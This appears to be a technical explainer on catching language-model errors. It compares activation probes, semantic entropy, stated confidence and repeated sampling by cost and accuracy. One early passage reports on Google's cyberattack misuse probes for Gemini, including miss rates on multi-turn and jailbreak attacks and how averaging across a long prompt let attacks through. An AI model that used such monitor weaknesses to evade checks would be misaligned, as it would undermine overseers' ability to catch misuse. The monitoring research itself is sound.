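Developers can set a probe's threshold according to how much harm each kind of mistake does. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind did this for probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The team chose the threshold that minimized a weighted average of error rates on a validation set. A false alarm on ordinary traffic had a weight of 50, a missed attack 5, and a false alarm on a harmless question about security 2. Attacks are very rare among real requests, so even a low rate of false alarms would block many legitimate users. Wrong answers are much more common than cyberattacks, and sending a flagged answer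 to a human reviewer does less harm than blocking a user, so an operator looking for errors would give false alarms less weight.

### What a probe costs to run

A forward pass takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. For a model with 70 billion parameters, that is about 140 billion operations per token. The probe's dot product on a vector of 8,192 numbers takes about 16,000. The probe therefore adds about one part in 8.5 million to the computation for a single token, and it usually runs once per answer. At two bytes per number, one vector takes 16 kilobytes, so storing one for each of a million answers takes about 16 gigabytes.

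Copying activations out of the network could still slow inference, since fast inference software isn't built to pause for it. Gao measured this delay for a model with 7 billion parameters. A forward pass on a single request took about 26 milliseconds, and capturing one layer's activations added no measurable delay. With eight requests at once, it added 0.067%. These measurements exclude the dot product that follows, which takes even less time.

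More elaborate probes take measurable time. Meyoyan and Del Corro timed probes that combine activations from every prompt token at every layer, and compared them with *guard models*, separate language models that screen each prompt before the main model receives it. The main model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, handled 2,000 prompts one at a time.

| Setup | Time per prompt | Peak GPU memory |
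|---|---|---|
| Main model alone | 26.4 ms | 6.5 GB |
| With pooling probe | 29.7 ms | 6.5 GB |
| With scoring-attention probe | 30.9 ms | 6.7 GB |
| With multi-head attention probe | 40.3 ms | 7.0 GB |
| With ToxicChat-T5 guard (0.8 billion parameters) | 88.3 ms | 8.0 GB |
| With WildGuard (7 billion) | 100.3 ms | 21.1 GB |
| With Llama Guard 3 (8 billion) | 123.2 ms | 22.8 GB |

The pooling probe averages the vectors or takes their largest values, and the attention probes learn which tokens and layers to weight most. The slowest probe adds 14 milliseconds, and the fastest guard model adds 62. The main model wrote only one output token per prompt, so the probes' added time is a larger share of its running time here than it would be in use. A probe that runs once on the prompt adds the same few milliseconds however long the answer is.

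Kramár and colleagues at Google attached misuse probes to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much larger model, and compared them with language models prompted to do the same classification. Their selected probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run and had a weighted error of 2.6%, against 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash as the classifier and 2.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The probe missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns of conversation, where Flash missed 14%, but it missed only 2% of attacks that used known jailbreaks, where Flash missed 9%. The work led Google to put misuse probes into the Gemini models its customers use, so probes can run in a commercial service at scale.

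These probes look for cyberattacks, toxic prompts or sentiment, and few of the published overhead measurements come from error probes. The overhead figures also apply to error probes, because the arithmetic is the same whatever the label means. Accuracy on these tasks doesn't predict accuracy on errors, because a request for attack code differs from most requests in subject and wording, whereas an answer with a wrong birthday differs from a correct one only in the date.

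One of the failures Google found probably also affects error probes, since it comes from the way a probe combines tokens. A linear probe that averaged its scores over all tokens missed 14% of attacks in short prompts and 99% of attacks in very long ones. If 20 tokens in a 100,000-token prompt each score 10 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.002. The selected probe takes a weighted average over each stretch of ten tokens and keeps the highest, and it missed only 3% of the long-prompt attacks. An error probe that averages over a ten-page answer could miss a single wrong sentence in the same way. Training on long inputs also works, but Kramár and colleagues found that it raised training costs 22-fold, because the saved activations no longer fit in the processors' memory.

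### Semantic entropy probes

Kossen and colleagues proposed training a probe without correctness labels. Their *semantic entropy probe* predicts how much a model's sampled answers would differ in meaning. For each training question, they generated one answer at temperature 0 and saved its activation vector. They also sampled ten more answers at temperature 1 and computed their semantic entropy, which ranges from 0 if all ten agree in meaning to 2.30 if all differ. After splitting the questions into high- and low-entropy groups at the cut-off that made the values within each group closest together, they trained a logistic regression to predict a question's group from its saved vector.

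The probe requires repeated sampling only during training. At ten answers per question, 5,000 training questions require 50,000 extra answers. Sampling ten answers for every live question would reach the same total after 5,000 questions and keep adding to it, while the probe adds only a dot product per question. The training questions need no answer key, so a company could use its own customers' questions, which partly solves the problem of unrepresentative training data. It would still need some graded answers to set the threshold.

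To check that the probe responds to the model's uncertainty, the researchers put a passage containing the answer in the prompt for each trivia question. Llama 2 7B's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's scores also fell, although it had never trained on prompts with such passages. The result on a set of biomedical questions was less convincing. Probes there scored very well even on early layers, which the researchers think is probably because many of the questions were yes-or-no. Such questions have few possible answers, so a probe can predict low entropy by recognizing the type of question.

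Semantic entropy probes and correctness probes detected errors about equally well on the kinds of question they were trained on. Across the combinations of model and answer length, the difference in AUROC ranged from 2.0 points in favor of correctness probes to 2.8 in favor of semantic entropy probes (one point is 0.01). On datasets that neither probe was trained on, semantic entropy probes did better for every combination, by 2.2 to 10.5 points. The largest lead, for short answers from Mistral 7B, had a standard error of 3.5 points. Sampling ten answers at test time detected errors better than either probe.

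Kossen and colleagues offer two explanations for why uncertainty probes do better than correctness probes on new questions. Uncertainty is a property of the model itself and may be easier to find in its activations than truth, which depends on the outside world. A correctness probe may also learn shortcuts that hold only in its training set, such as recognizing a subject on which the model is weak.

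Like repeated sampling, a semantic entropy probe misses errors that the model makes consistently. Its training labels them as low entropy, so it learns to treat them as safe. An operator who worries about such errors therefore has a reason to collect correctness labels, even though the entropy probe, which doesn't need them, generalizes better to new topics. The experiments used models from 2023 and 2024 that answered in at most a sentence, so the probe would need a new test on models that reason at length before answering.

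### Keeping a probe working

A probe's weights apply to one layer of one model. Other models arrange their activations differently, often in vectors of a different length. After switching models, an engineer can keep the questions and the answer key but must run the new model, grade its answers and save new activations. If software does the grading, this takes only computing time. Rathmayr and colleagues needed 14 to 50 minutes per model to process their 15,090 responses and fit a probe. They did not have to generate answers because the benchmark supplied them. If people do the grading, most of the labeling cost recurs, because the old labels describe the old model's mistakes.

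After a smaller update that leaves the network's shape unchanged, operators may be tempted to keep using the old probe. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested this with safety probes on several open models. The probes mostly survived *quantization*, which stores the weights with fewer bits to save memory, but often degraded after *fine-tuning*, further training on a smaller set of examples. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found a similar split. On a model with 3 billion parameters, standard probes lost roughly 8 to 10 points of AUROC after a short round of training in refusing harmful requests. In Duan's tests, the amount of degradation depended heavily on what the probe detected, with probes for private information degrading most and probes for refusals staying comparatively stable. Neither paper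 tests error probes, so an operator can't infer how quickly one would degrade. Duan recommends rechecking a probe after every fine-tuning run, which for an error probe requires keeping a labeled test set.

Numerical precision can also affect a probe, because rounding to 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers changes every activation slightly. Rathmayr and colleagues accidentally trained probes at one precision and ran them at another, which lowered AUROC by 0.02 to 0.16. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, tested this systematically on three open models and found much smaller effects. Across 1,392 changes of precision or batch size, the accuracy of probes that read the last token of the prompt never changed by more than half a percentage point, and only 0.076% of individual verdicts changed.

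The two results are hard to reconcile from what the papers report. Khatri's probes classified film reviews and spam messages, tasks that may tolerate more error than deciding whether an answer is supported. Rathmayr and colleagues made their comparison by accident and do not say which precisions they compared. Matching the precision takes no extra effort, so it is the sensible default.

Khatri also found a larger effect once the model starts to write. With a common 16-bit format and the model always picking the most likely token, changing only the number of requests the server handled together changed the twentieth token in 25% of cases. Probe verdicts changed in 12.9% of the cases where the text had diverged, but in only about 0.1% of those where it had not. When the text diverged, the probe was classifying different text, so a changed verdict was not necessarily a mistake. Still, the same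 question can raise an alarm on a busy server and none on a quiet one.

Handling new kinds of question probably takes the most work, because it requires new labels. When Gros and Devanbu mixed four sets of programming problems in training and testing, their probes picked out the wrong lines in GPT-4o's code with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.78. When they tested on a set left out of training, the AUROC fell to between 0.55 and 0.67. All four sets contained Python functions from the same model, so an operator might have treated them as a single task. On functions from real GitHub projects, the probes' probabilities were barely better than giving every line the average error rate.

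### Reader models for closed APIs

Customers of GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 cannot access the models' activations, but they can run a reader model over the question and the finished answer on their own hardware and probe the reader's activations. Rathmayr and colleagues built such a system for answers based on retrieved documents. Their reader processes the documents, the question and the answer without generating text. A logistic regression on the average activation of the answer's tokens then estimates the probability that the documents do not support some part of the answer.

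One probe worked for answers from six models, with an AUROC of 0.879 to 0.894 depending on the reader model. Leaving one of the six out of the training data lowered the AUROC on its answers by about 0.02. Readers with 3 billion to 14 billion parameters took 60 to 198 milliseconds per answer, nearly all of it for the forward pass. The dot product took less than half a millisecond, so a reader takes far more compute than a probe on a model's own activations. The customer also needs a GPU that can hold the reader, and must run each answer through the reader before showing that answer to anyone who relies on the check.

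A simpler method is to ask the same open model whether the answer is supported. Rathmayr and colleagues tried this with each of their four readers, using the probability of "Yes" as the score. The AUROC ranged from 0.418, worse than guessing, to 0.728. Like the probe, asking takes one forward pass, so the probe's advantage comes from the activations and the labeled training data rather than from extra compute.

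Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026), in *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, found little benefit from larger readers. Their seven readers differed 18-fold in size, but the AUROCs lay within 2.3 points of each other. On RAGTruth, a Llama reader with 3 billion parameters beat one with 8 billion. *CORTEX* (2026) uses an open reader's activations to mark individual hallucinated tokens in a closed model's answer, which would let a user check one sentence instead of the whole reply.

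A reader model has no access to the activations of the model that wrote the answer. When DeepSeek-V3 answers a birthday question with 3 July, its activations may reflect that many other dates were nearly as likely, but the reader receives only the date. If the reader's training data included the correct birthday, its activations may reflect the conflict between the two dates. Otherwise the probe can learn only that models often get the birthdays of lesser-known people wrong, and it would give the same score to 3 July and to the correct date.

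The loss from probing a separate reader model is smaller when the evidence is in the text itself. An unsupported claim conflicts with documents that the reader also receives, and a bug is in the code. Gros and Devanbu probed code written by Qwen2.5-Coder 7B through both that model's own activations and those of a reader with 0.5 billion parameters. The AUROC for finding wrong lines was 0.83 with the model's own activations and 0.82 with the reader's. On four sets of problems that the probes had not trained on, the model's own activations did better on two, the reader's did better on the GitHub functions, and the two tied on the other. Access to the activations of the model that wrote the code therefore helped little. The gap could be much wider for facts recalled from memory, which these experiments don't measure.

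Reader models simplify upkeep, because the probe's weights still apply to the reader's activations when a provider replaces the model behind its API. But the new model's mistakes may differ and will probably be rarer. In the RAGTruth test set, 35% of the answers contained unsupported claims. For two of the six models the rate was only about 10%, and on their answers the probe's *F1* at a threshold of 0.5 was about 0.40, compared with 0.74 to 0.76 over all six. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of bad answers caught, and is 1 for a perfect detector. A customer who applies such a probe to a stronger model would at least have to choose a new threshold, using graded answers from that model.

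## Verbalized confidence: text access and a few extra tokens

Customers who get neither activations nor logprobs can still ask the model how sure it is. But the number it gives is hard to act on until they have graded many answers from their own task.

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, introduced the idea as "verbalized probability", meant to express uncertainty about a claim rather than about its wording. They trained GPT-3 on about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems, each paired with GPT-3's answer and, as the confidence, its accuracy on that type of problem. On new questions with several right answers each, such as naming a prime below 208, the trained model's stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.22, better than the 0.34 for a constant confidence chosen on the training set. On multiplication and division, it only matched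 the constant.

*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) then showed that chat models of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, could often state useful probabilities without extra training.

### Ways to ask

The shortest method is to ask for the answer and a probability that it is right in the same reply. A developer might write, "On what day and month was Adam Tauman Kalai born? Give the date and the probability, from 0 to 100, that it is right." The model might reply, "3 July, 90".

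The developer can instead send the question and the finished answer back in a follow-up prompt that requests only the probability. Or the developer can ask for several candidate answers with a probability for each and keep the most likely one. If the model lists four dates, it may give 3 July only 30%. Tian and colleagues took this idea from psychology research, which found that people become less overconfident after considering alternatives. The model can also choose from a list of phrases such as "likely" or "almost certain", which the developer then converts into probabilities.

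Tian and colleagues compared these formats on GPT-3.5. The table shows the expected calibration error (lower is better) on trivia questions and science exam questions.

| Format | TriviaQA | SciQ |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among ten sampled answers, for comparison | 0.140 | 0.256 |
| One guess, number in the same reply | 0.068 | 0.234 |
| One guess, number in a follow-up | 0.131 | 0.340 |
| Four guesses with numbers, same reply | 0.054 | 0.065 |
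| Phrases, converted by a survey of 123 people | 0.062 | 0.166 |
| Phrases, converted using graded answers | 0.058 | 0.064 |

Asking for four guesses helped a lot on the science questions but hardly at all on trivia. It also takes about four times as many answer tokens, which adds few when the answer is a date but many when it is a page of prose.

For newer models, it is unclear whether a confidence score detects errors better when the model gives it in the same reply as the answer or in a follow-up. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, tested Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash on 99 trivia questions. Scores from the same reply had an AUROC of 0.937 for Sonnet and 0.956 for DeepSeek, while scores from a follow-up had 0.959 and 0.920. The models made only eight and nine errors, so these differences could easily be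 due to chance.

Stated confidence seems to detect errors better when the model gives it after the answer. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compared confidence stated before and after solving a problem. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 on mathematics, the AUROC was 0.500 before and 0.791 after. The gains on factual questions were modest.

In longer text, a model can state its confidence in each claim. Meyer and colleagues had DeepSeek Flash write five biographical claims about each of 20 people and give a confidence for each claim. Average confidence was 0.92 for claims that Wikipedia supported and 0.83 for claims that it contradicted. Only five claims were contradicted, and one of those had a confidence of at least 0.90.

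The wording of the request also changes the confidence a model states. Confidences from two formats that Ghosh and colleagues tried, one of them a 0–100 integer, had a correlation of only 0.126. *Look It Up* (2025) found correlations of 0.84 to 0.88 on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet, but its two requests were near-paraphrases. When Meyer and colleagues reworded the follow-up question and kept the answers fixed, 4% to 9% of answers crossed a confidence threshold of 0.8. A developer who edits the confidence request should test the threshold again.

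The stated number is easy to confuse with P(True), which needs logprobs. Meyer and colleagues call their follow-up number "P(True)" although the model writes it out. The two can perform very differently on the same answers. In *Not One Belief* (2026), the stated number had an AUROC of 0.564 when the model first answered, while P(True) had an AUROC near 0.85.

### What asking costs

Suppose a prompt has 1,000 tokens and the answer has 40. The first output token takes half a second, and each later one takes 20 milliseconds. Asking for a confidence score in the same reply might add 30 tokens to the prompt and 8 to the output. The user waits 0.16 seconds longer, and the model doesn't have to process the prompt again.

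A follow-up call resends the original prompt with the answer and the new question, about 1,070 input tokens in total. Prompt caching lowers the price of the repeated part. The model then writes perhaps five tokens. The call cannot start until the answer is finished, so it adds another delay before the first token, for a total extra wait of about 0.6 seconds.

Reasoning can make the difference much larger. When the model states its confidence in the same reply as the answer, it reasons once for both. A follow-up call may set off new reasoning, which developers cannot turn off on models such as GPT-6 Astra. If the model reasons for 300 tokens before stating its confidence, the follow-up uses 305 output tokens, compared with 8 in the same reply, and the extra wait grows to 6.6 seconds. A low reasoning-effort setting may shorten the wait. The wait doesn't matter to a company that checks answers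 overnight.

Asking for confidence in the original prompt can make the answer less accurate, while a follow-up leaves that prompt unchanged. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) gave small models a system prompt with ten confidence phrases to choose from. Five of the seven models answered fewer than 5% of trivia questions correctly, compared with 59% to 76% when the prompt asked for confidence as a percentage. This result comes from one prompt, and larger models may handle it better, but a developer should compare accuracy with and without the confidence request before adopting it.

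In a follow-up, the developer can also present the answer as the model's own or as the user's. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) tested this by asking models about the same answer both ways.

### Turning a stated number into a threshold

Suppose a company grades 200 of its model's answers and sorts them by the confidence the model stated.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right |
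|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 46 | 92% |
| 90% | 100 | 64 | 64% |
| 70% | 50 | 20 | 40% |

*Recalibration* replaces each stated confidence with the share of answers at that confidence that were right, so 90% becomes 64%. If a wrong answer costs $20 and a human check costs $2, checking is worthwhile when the chance of error exceeds 10%. A stated 90% implies a chance of error of exactly 10%, so without recalibration the company would check only the 50 answers marked 70% and let 40 wrong answers through. After recalibration, it would also check the 100 answers marked 90%, spending $200 more to catch 36 errors that would have cost $720.

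The decision is harder for answers marked 95%. Of the 50 graded, 46 were right, so the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 19%. If it is actually 8%, the company would need to grade roughly 500 of these answers to be confident that the rate is below 10%. Only a quarter of its answers are marked 95%, so it would have to grade about 2,000 answers in total. Getting a model to state its confidence requires no labels, but setting a reliable threshold on that confidence can take as many labels as training a small probe.

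The labels should come from the company's own task. With the same prompt, Tian and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's calibration error was 0.068 on trivia, 0.234 on science questions and 0.389 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. A correction fitted to the trivia questions would barely change the model's stated confidence, leaving it far too high on the science questions.

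Fewer labels are enough if the correction has only one adjustable value. Tian and colleagues used temperature scaling, which for a single answer that is either right or wrong becomes

p′ = p^β / (p^β + (1 − p)^β).

Here p is the stated confidence, p′ is the corrected one, and β is a number fitted to graded answers. They fitted β on a fifth of their questions, about 200 per dataset, which cut the error on the science questions from 0.234 to 0.084. On the company's answers, a β of 0.26 turns 90% into 64%. But it also turns 95% into 68% and 70% into 55%, when 92% and 40% of those answers were graded correct. The formula always leaves 50% at 50%, so no β can correct a model that is right only 40% of the time when it states 70%. The company has to choose between a simple correction that fits badly and a separate value for each stated number, which requires grading more answers.

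### When most answers get the same number

Recalibration cannot separate answers that share a stated confidence, and models use only a few values on the scale. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, tested six models on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions, and found that each model's three most common confidence values covered 78% to 92% of its answers.

Gemini 3.1 Pro stated a confidence of 100 for 68% of its answers, and about 79% of those were right. In 1,000 answers, about 684 would be marked 100 and about 144 of those would be wrong, which is about two-thirds of the model's errors. Recalibration would lower the confidence for all 684 to 79%, which is more accurate but doesn't show which 144 are wrong, so the operator has to check all of them or none. The lower scores are still informative, which is why the overall AUROC was 0.79.

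Small models can be worse. Cacioli asked seven models with 3 to 9 billion parameters to state their confidence in their answers to 524 trivia questions as a percentage. On average, 92% of the answers had a confidence of 95% or higher, and two models never went below 50%. The AUROC ranged from 0.53 to 0.68, and the few answers with lower confidence account for all of the improvement over chance (0.5). Harder questions tended to get lower average confidence across the models, so the stated confidence contained some information about difficulty. Cacioli tested only one short prompt, with the model always picking its most likely token, so a more elaborate prompt might do better.

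He recommends screening the signal before calibrating it. The operator labels a stated confidence of 50% or more as high and anything less as low, then compares these labels with the grades. The signal fails if more than 95% of answers get the same label, or if the model states fewer than three different confidence values. It also fails if at least 95% of wrong answers are labelled high and the sample is large enough to be sure of this. An operator who wants to reject answers below 80% confidence would have to raise the cut-off to 80%.

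A shorter confidence scale can help a little. Dai and Wang found that every model's confidence separated right from wrong answers better on a scale of 0 to 20 than on 0 to 100. Their measure was a ratio that equals 1 when the confidence captures all the information available from the task. The shorter scale raised it from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.82 to 0.89 for Llama 4 Maverick, and it takes no extra tokens. A user with logprobs could also break ties by averaging every number the model might have written, weighted by its probability.

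### How a model arrives at the number

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, investigates when a model computes the confidence it states. The model might reassess the question and answer when asked for its confidence, or it might already have formed an estimate by the time it finishes answering and retrieve it on request. The experiments mostly used Google's open model Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions. The prompt contained the question, the model's earlier answer, a line break and then the request for a confidence.

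The evidence suggests that the model stores a confidence estimate at the line break just after the answer. The researchers computed the average difference in activations between very confident and very unconfident cases. Adding this difference to the activation at the line break raised the stated confidence, and subtracting it lowered the confidence. The same change one token later had no effect. They also copied the line-break activation from a low-confidence case into a high-confidence one, and the stated confidence fell although the question and answer stayed the same.

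They then blocked *attention*, the mechanism through which a model uses earlier tokens when it processes a later one. Preventing the last prompt token from attending to the question and answer changed the stated confidence in about 10% of cases, no more than preventing it from attending to an irrelevant token. Preventing it from attending to the line break changed the confidence in about 21%. The line break comes before the request, and a token's activation can't depend on later text, so the model computes the estimate whether or not anybody asks for it.

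Stated confidence reflects more than the answer's logprobs. Six measures based on logprobs together explained 10% of its variation, and the activations at the line break explained a further 38%. But stated confidence was worse at detecting errors than the answer's average logprob, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

For models that answer directly, a follow-up call probably adds little information if the confidence estimate already exists when the answer ends. This fits the small differences that Meyer and colleagues found. Someone with access to the activations could skip the question and train a probe on the line break. The pattern was less clear in Magistral Small, a reasoning model, where information about confidence was also spread over the reasoning and disrupting the line break alone had no clear effect.

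### *The Knowing-Saying Gap*

A model may have information about an error that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (August 2026) tested this with 500 software-generated arithmetic problems that take two to four steps. The software put a wrong result into the model's earlier steps, then recalculated every later step in the prompt from that value. Together with the error-free versions, this made 1,400 test cases. The errors were of five kinds: a result off by one, a wrong operation such as adding instead of multiplying, a wrong unit, a result ten times too large, and a percentage taken the wrong way round (30% instead of 70%).

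The researchers tested four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, including one, Qwen3-4B, both with and without reasoning turned on. At each layer, they trained a logistic-regression probe to tell prompts with a planted error from clean ones. They also tested whether the probe's score predicted failure, meaning that the model got the final answer wrong with the error in the prompt and right without it. The table gives the AUROC of the best probe on the last prompt token and of the best signal based on token probabilities.

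| Model | Probe: is there a planted error? | Best token-probability signal: is there a planted error? | Probe: will the final answer fail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.985 | 0.574 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.993 | 0.622 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.994 | 0.587 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.990 | 0.637 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning on | 0.989 | 0.694 | 0.50 |

The probes found the planted errors almost perfectly. They also detected kinds of error they had not been trained on, with an AUROC above 0.91 in every case. But they did no better than chance at predicting which errors would make the final answer wrong. The researchers had expected an alarm that persisted over several steps to predict failure better than a single high score, but it did not.

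Stated confidence did no better. When the models were asked for a score out of ten, their scores clustered at the two ends of the scale, and the error rate was about the same at both. When they weren't asked for a score, the models that answered directly never hedged in 258 cases each. Asking for a score didn't improve their accuracy either.

The probe beat stated confidence at detecting errors in the prompt, which is useful for a software agent that builds on its own earlier steps. But neither signal helped detect whether the final answer was wrong, which is what an operator usually wants to know. The planted errors also differ from a model's own mistakes, because the software wrote them into the prompt and the model could check them against the problem.

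One of the interventions supports the view that detecting an error is different from predicting its effect. In it, the model redid the corrupted step whenever the probe raised an alarm. The alarm rate fell from 96–100% to 32–39%, but accuracy did not rise to match, and the procedure made right answers wrong nearly as often as it corrected wrong ones. Another method sampled four continuations and kept the one with the lowest probe score. On Llama 3.1 8B, it corrected four wrong answers and made no right ones wrong, but it increased compute about tenfold.

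The four models were weak at the task, which limits how far the findings extend. They answered only 23% to 31% of the clean problems correctly, and only those problems could count as failures, so the test of failure prediction uses a minority of the cases. Reasoning lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 29% to 13% on clean problems and from 28% to 1% on problems with a planted error. Its replies with reasoning averaged only about 90 tokens, so a length limit or something else in the setup may have caused part of that drop. Larger models that state a wider range of confidences, as Gemma 3 27B did, could give a different result.

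## Repeated sampling: no special access, many times the computation

A model that gives a confidence of 100 for most of its answers may still answer differently when asked the same question again. Repeated sampling measures this variation. It needs only the model's text output, but according to Kossen and colleagues it takes 5 to 10 times as much computation in total as answering once, which is why they developed semantic entropy probes.

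Most methods first generate a *main answer* for the user, usually at a temperature at or near 0. They then send the same prompt to the model N more times at a higher temperature, and a program compares the replies. The methods differ mainly in how they compare replies.

### Exact matching for short answers

A program can compare dates, numbers or multiple-choice letters as plain text. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, describe a toolkit of error signals that includes the *exact match rate*:

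EMR = (samples identical to the main answer) / N.

The prompt should ask for a fixed format, since "3 July" and "July 3rd" don't match. The user can also replace the main answer with the most common answer among the samples, for example serving 15 June if the main answer is 3 July but six of ten samples give 15 June.

A rate estimated from ten samples is noisy. If the model gives a particular answer 70% of the time, a rule that passes answers with a rate of 0.8 or more, meaning at least eight of ten samples match, will still pass that answer in 38% of trials.

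Exact matching needs no second model and takes almost no time once the samples have arrived, but Bouchard and Chauhan consider it poorly suited to tasks without a single right answer, such as summaries.

### Semantic entropy for sentences

*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced semantic entropy to remove the dependence on phrasing. The user samples N answers, and a program groups those that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each *entails* the other, meaning that if one is true the other must be too. The program includes the question in the comparison because "Paris" entails "The capital of France is Paris" only as an answer to a question such as "What is the capital of France?"

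The program takes the answers one at a time. It compares each with one member of every existing group and starts a new group if none matches. It then computes the entropy of the groups:

SE = −Σ p_c log p_c,

where p_c is the probability of group c. A user with logprobs can estimate p_c by adding up the probabilities of the answers in the group and rescaling the totals to sum to 1. Without logprobs, p_c is the share of the N answers that fall in the group. Farquhar and colleagues call this the discrete version and found that it performed about as well, so customers with text-only access lose little here.

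Suppose ten answers fall into groups of 6, 3 and 1. Then

SE = −(0.6 log 0.6 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.1 log 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90.

Semantic entropy also depends on how the minority answers divide, which the size of the largest group doesn't show.

| Group sizes among ten answers | Share in the largest group | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 0 |
| 6, 4 | 60% | 0.67 |
| 6, 3, 1 | 60% | 0.90 |
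| 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 60% | 1.23 |
| Ten groups of 1 | 10% | 2.30 |

Counting the groups is a cruder option. Kuhn and colleagues sampled ten answers per question from a model with 30 billion parameters. On trivia, the number of distinct meanings predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.83 for semantic entropy. On questions about a supplied passage, the AUROC was 0.66 for the number of meanings and 0.77 for semantic entropy.

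Semantic entropy scores the question, so it is the same whichever answer the operator serves. In the example with groups of 6, 3 and 1, the score is 0.90 whether the main answer agrees with six of the ten samples or only one. This may suit an operator deciding whether the model can handle a question, but judging one particular answer requires a score that compares that answer with the samples. Bouchard and Chauhan include one, the *non-contradiction probability*. An entailment model estimates the probability that the main answer and each sample contradict each other, in both directions, and the score is 1 minus the average of these probabilities over all samples.

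Thresholds for semantic entropy don't carry over between implementations. *Hallucination Filtering in Radiology Vision-Language Models Using Discrete Semantic Entropy* (2025) uses 15 answers per question and base-10 logarithms, so the maximum entropy is 1.18, and it tests cut-offs of 0.6 and 0.3. The 6, 3, 1 example scores 0.39 in base 10, so the lower cut-off would discard the question and the higher one would keep it. Bouchard and Chauhan divide the entropy by its maximum and subtract the result from 1, which gives the example a confidence of 0.61. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for such detectors, uses the raw entropy, whose maximum grows with the number of samples.

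Grouping can introduce errors. Kuhn and colleagues labeled 300 generated answers by hand and found that their entailment model was right for 92.7% on trivia and 95.5% on the passage questions. Some errors come instead from the rule that answers in a group must entail each other. Farquhar and colleagues asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and the samples gave either "1998" or "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the program split them into two groups and flagged a correct answer.

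### SelfCheckGPT and longer answers

Two accurate biographies of the same person rarely entail each other, because one may describe her family and the other her career. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, got around this by checking one sentence at a time. They generated a main passage at temperature 0 and 20 more at temperature 1. For every sentence in the main passage and every sample, a language model received the sample as context and answered whether it supported the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "No" as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and the score for sentence i is the average over the N samples:

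S(i) = (1/N) Σ xᵢₙ.

If a sentence says someone was born on 3 July and 3 of 20 samples support it, its score is 0.85. The passage's score is the average of its sentence scores.

Two variants score the sentence without the language model. One uses DeBERTa, a much smaller model trained to recognize entailment, to estimate the probability that a sample contradicts the sentence. The other counts how often each word appears in the samples and scores the sentence by its rarest word.

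The researchers tested these on 238 Wikipedia-style passages written by GPT-3, averaging 185 tokens and eight sentences. Human annotators marked errors in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve for finding those sentences. This summarizes, over all thresholds, what share of flagged sentences contain errors and what share of sentences with errors are flagged. Random guessing scores 0.730, the proportion of sentences with errors. The last column gives the correlation with human ratings of whole passages.

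| Method | Comparisons per passage | Finding wrong sentences | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's least likely token, no samples | None | 0.875 | 0.58 |
| Rarest word in the samples | Word counts only | 0.856 | 0.65 |
| DeBERTa | About 160 short runs | 0.925 | 0.74 |
| Language model asked about support | About 160 requests | 0.934 | 0.78 |

Using a language model to compare sentences with samples worked best, but Manakul and colleagues call it computationally heavy and suggest that DeBERTa may be the most practical choice. Comparing each of a passage's eight sentences with 20 samples takes 160 requests. Each request includes a whole 185-token sample, so the comparisons use about 30,000 input tokens per passage, in addition to the 3,700 output tokens needed to generate the samples.

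Replacing the samples with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article left the language-model check about equally good at finding wrong sentences (0.936) but raised its correlation with human ratings to 0.86. A trusted reference text is therefore worth using when one exists, but samples are a fair substitute.

The method can flag a true detail as an error because other samples omit it. If the detail appears in only 5 of 20 samples, the language model should answer "No" for the other 15, giving a score of 0.75. A single score per sentence also cannot separate true claims from false ones in the same sentence. The passages came from a 2022 model and were mostly about individual people, so the results may not hold for current models or other subjects.

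Farquhar and colleagues handled long answers by breaking them into claims. GPT-4 wrote biographies of 21 people, and the researchers extracted 150 claims, about seven per biography. For each claim, a language model wrote questions that the claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times. The researchers computed the semantic entropy of those answers together with the original claim, and averaged it over the questions. At two questions per claim, a seven-claim biography needs 42 short answers, plus the requests that extract the claims and write the questions. The researchers didn't use the simpler method of resampling each sentence in its place because the new sentences often covered a different part of the person's life.

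### The cost formula

Let the prompt have P tokens, the visible answer A tokens and the hidden reasoning R tokens. Beyond the main answer, N samples add

N × (R + A) output tokens and N × P input tokens,

plus the comparisons. Each entailment check runs in one direction, so comparing every pair of N answers takes up to N(N − 1) checks, or 90 for ten answers.

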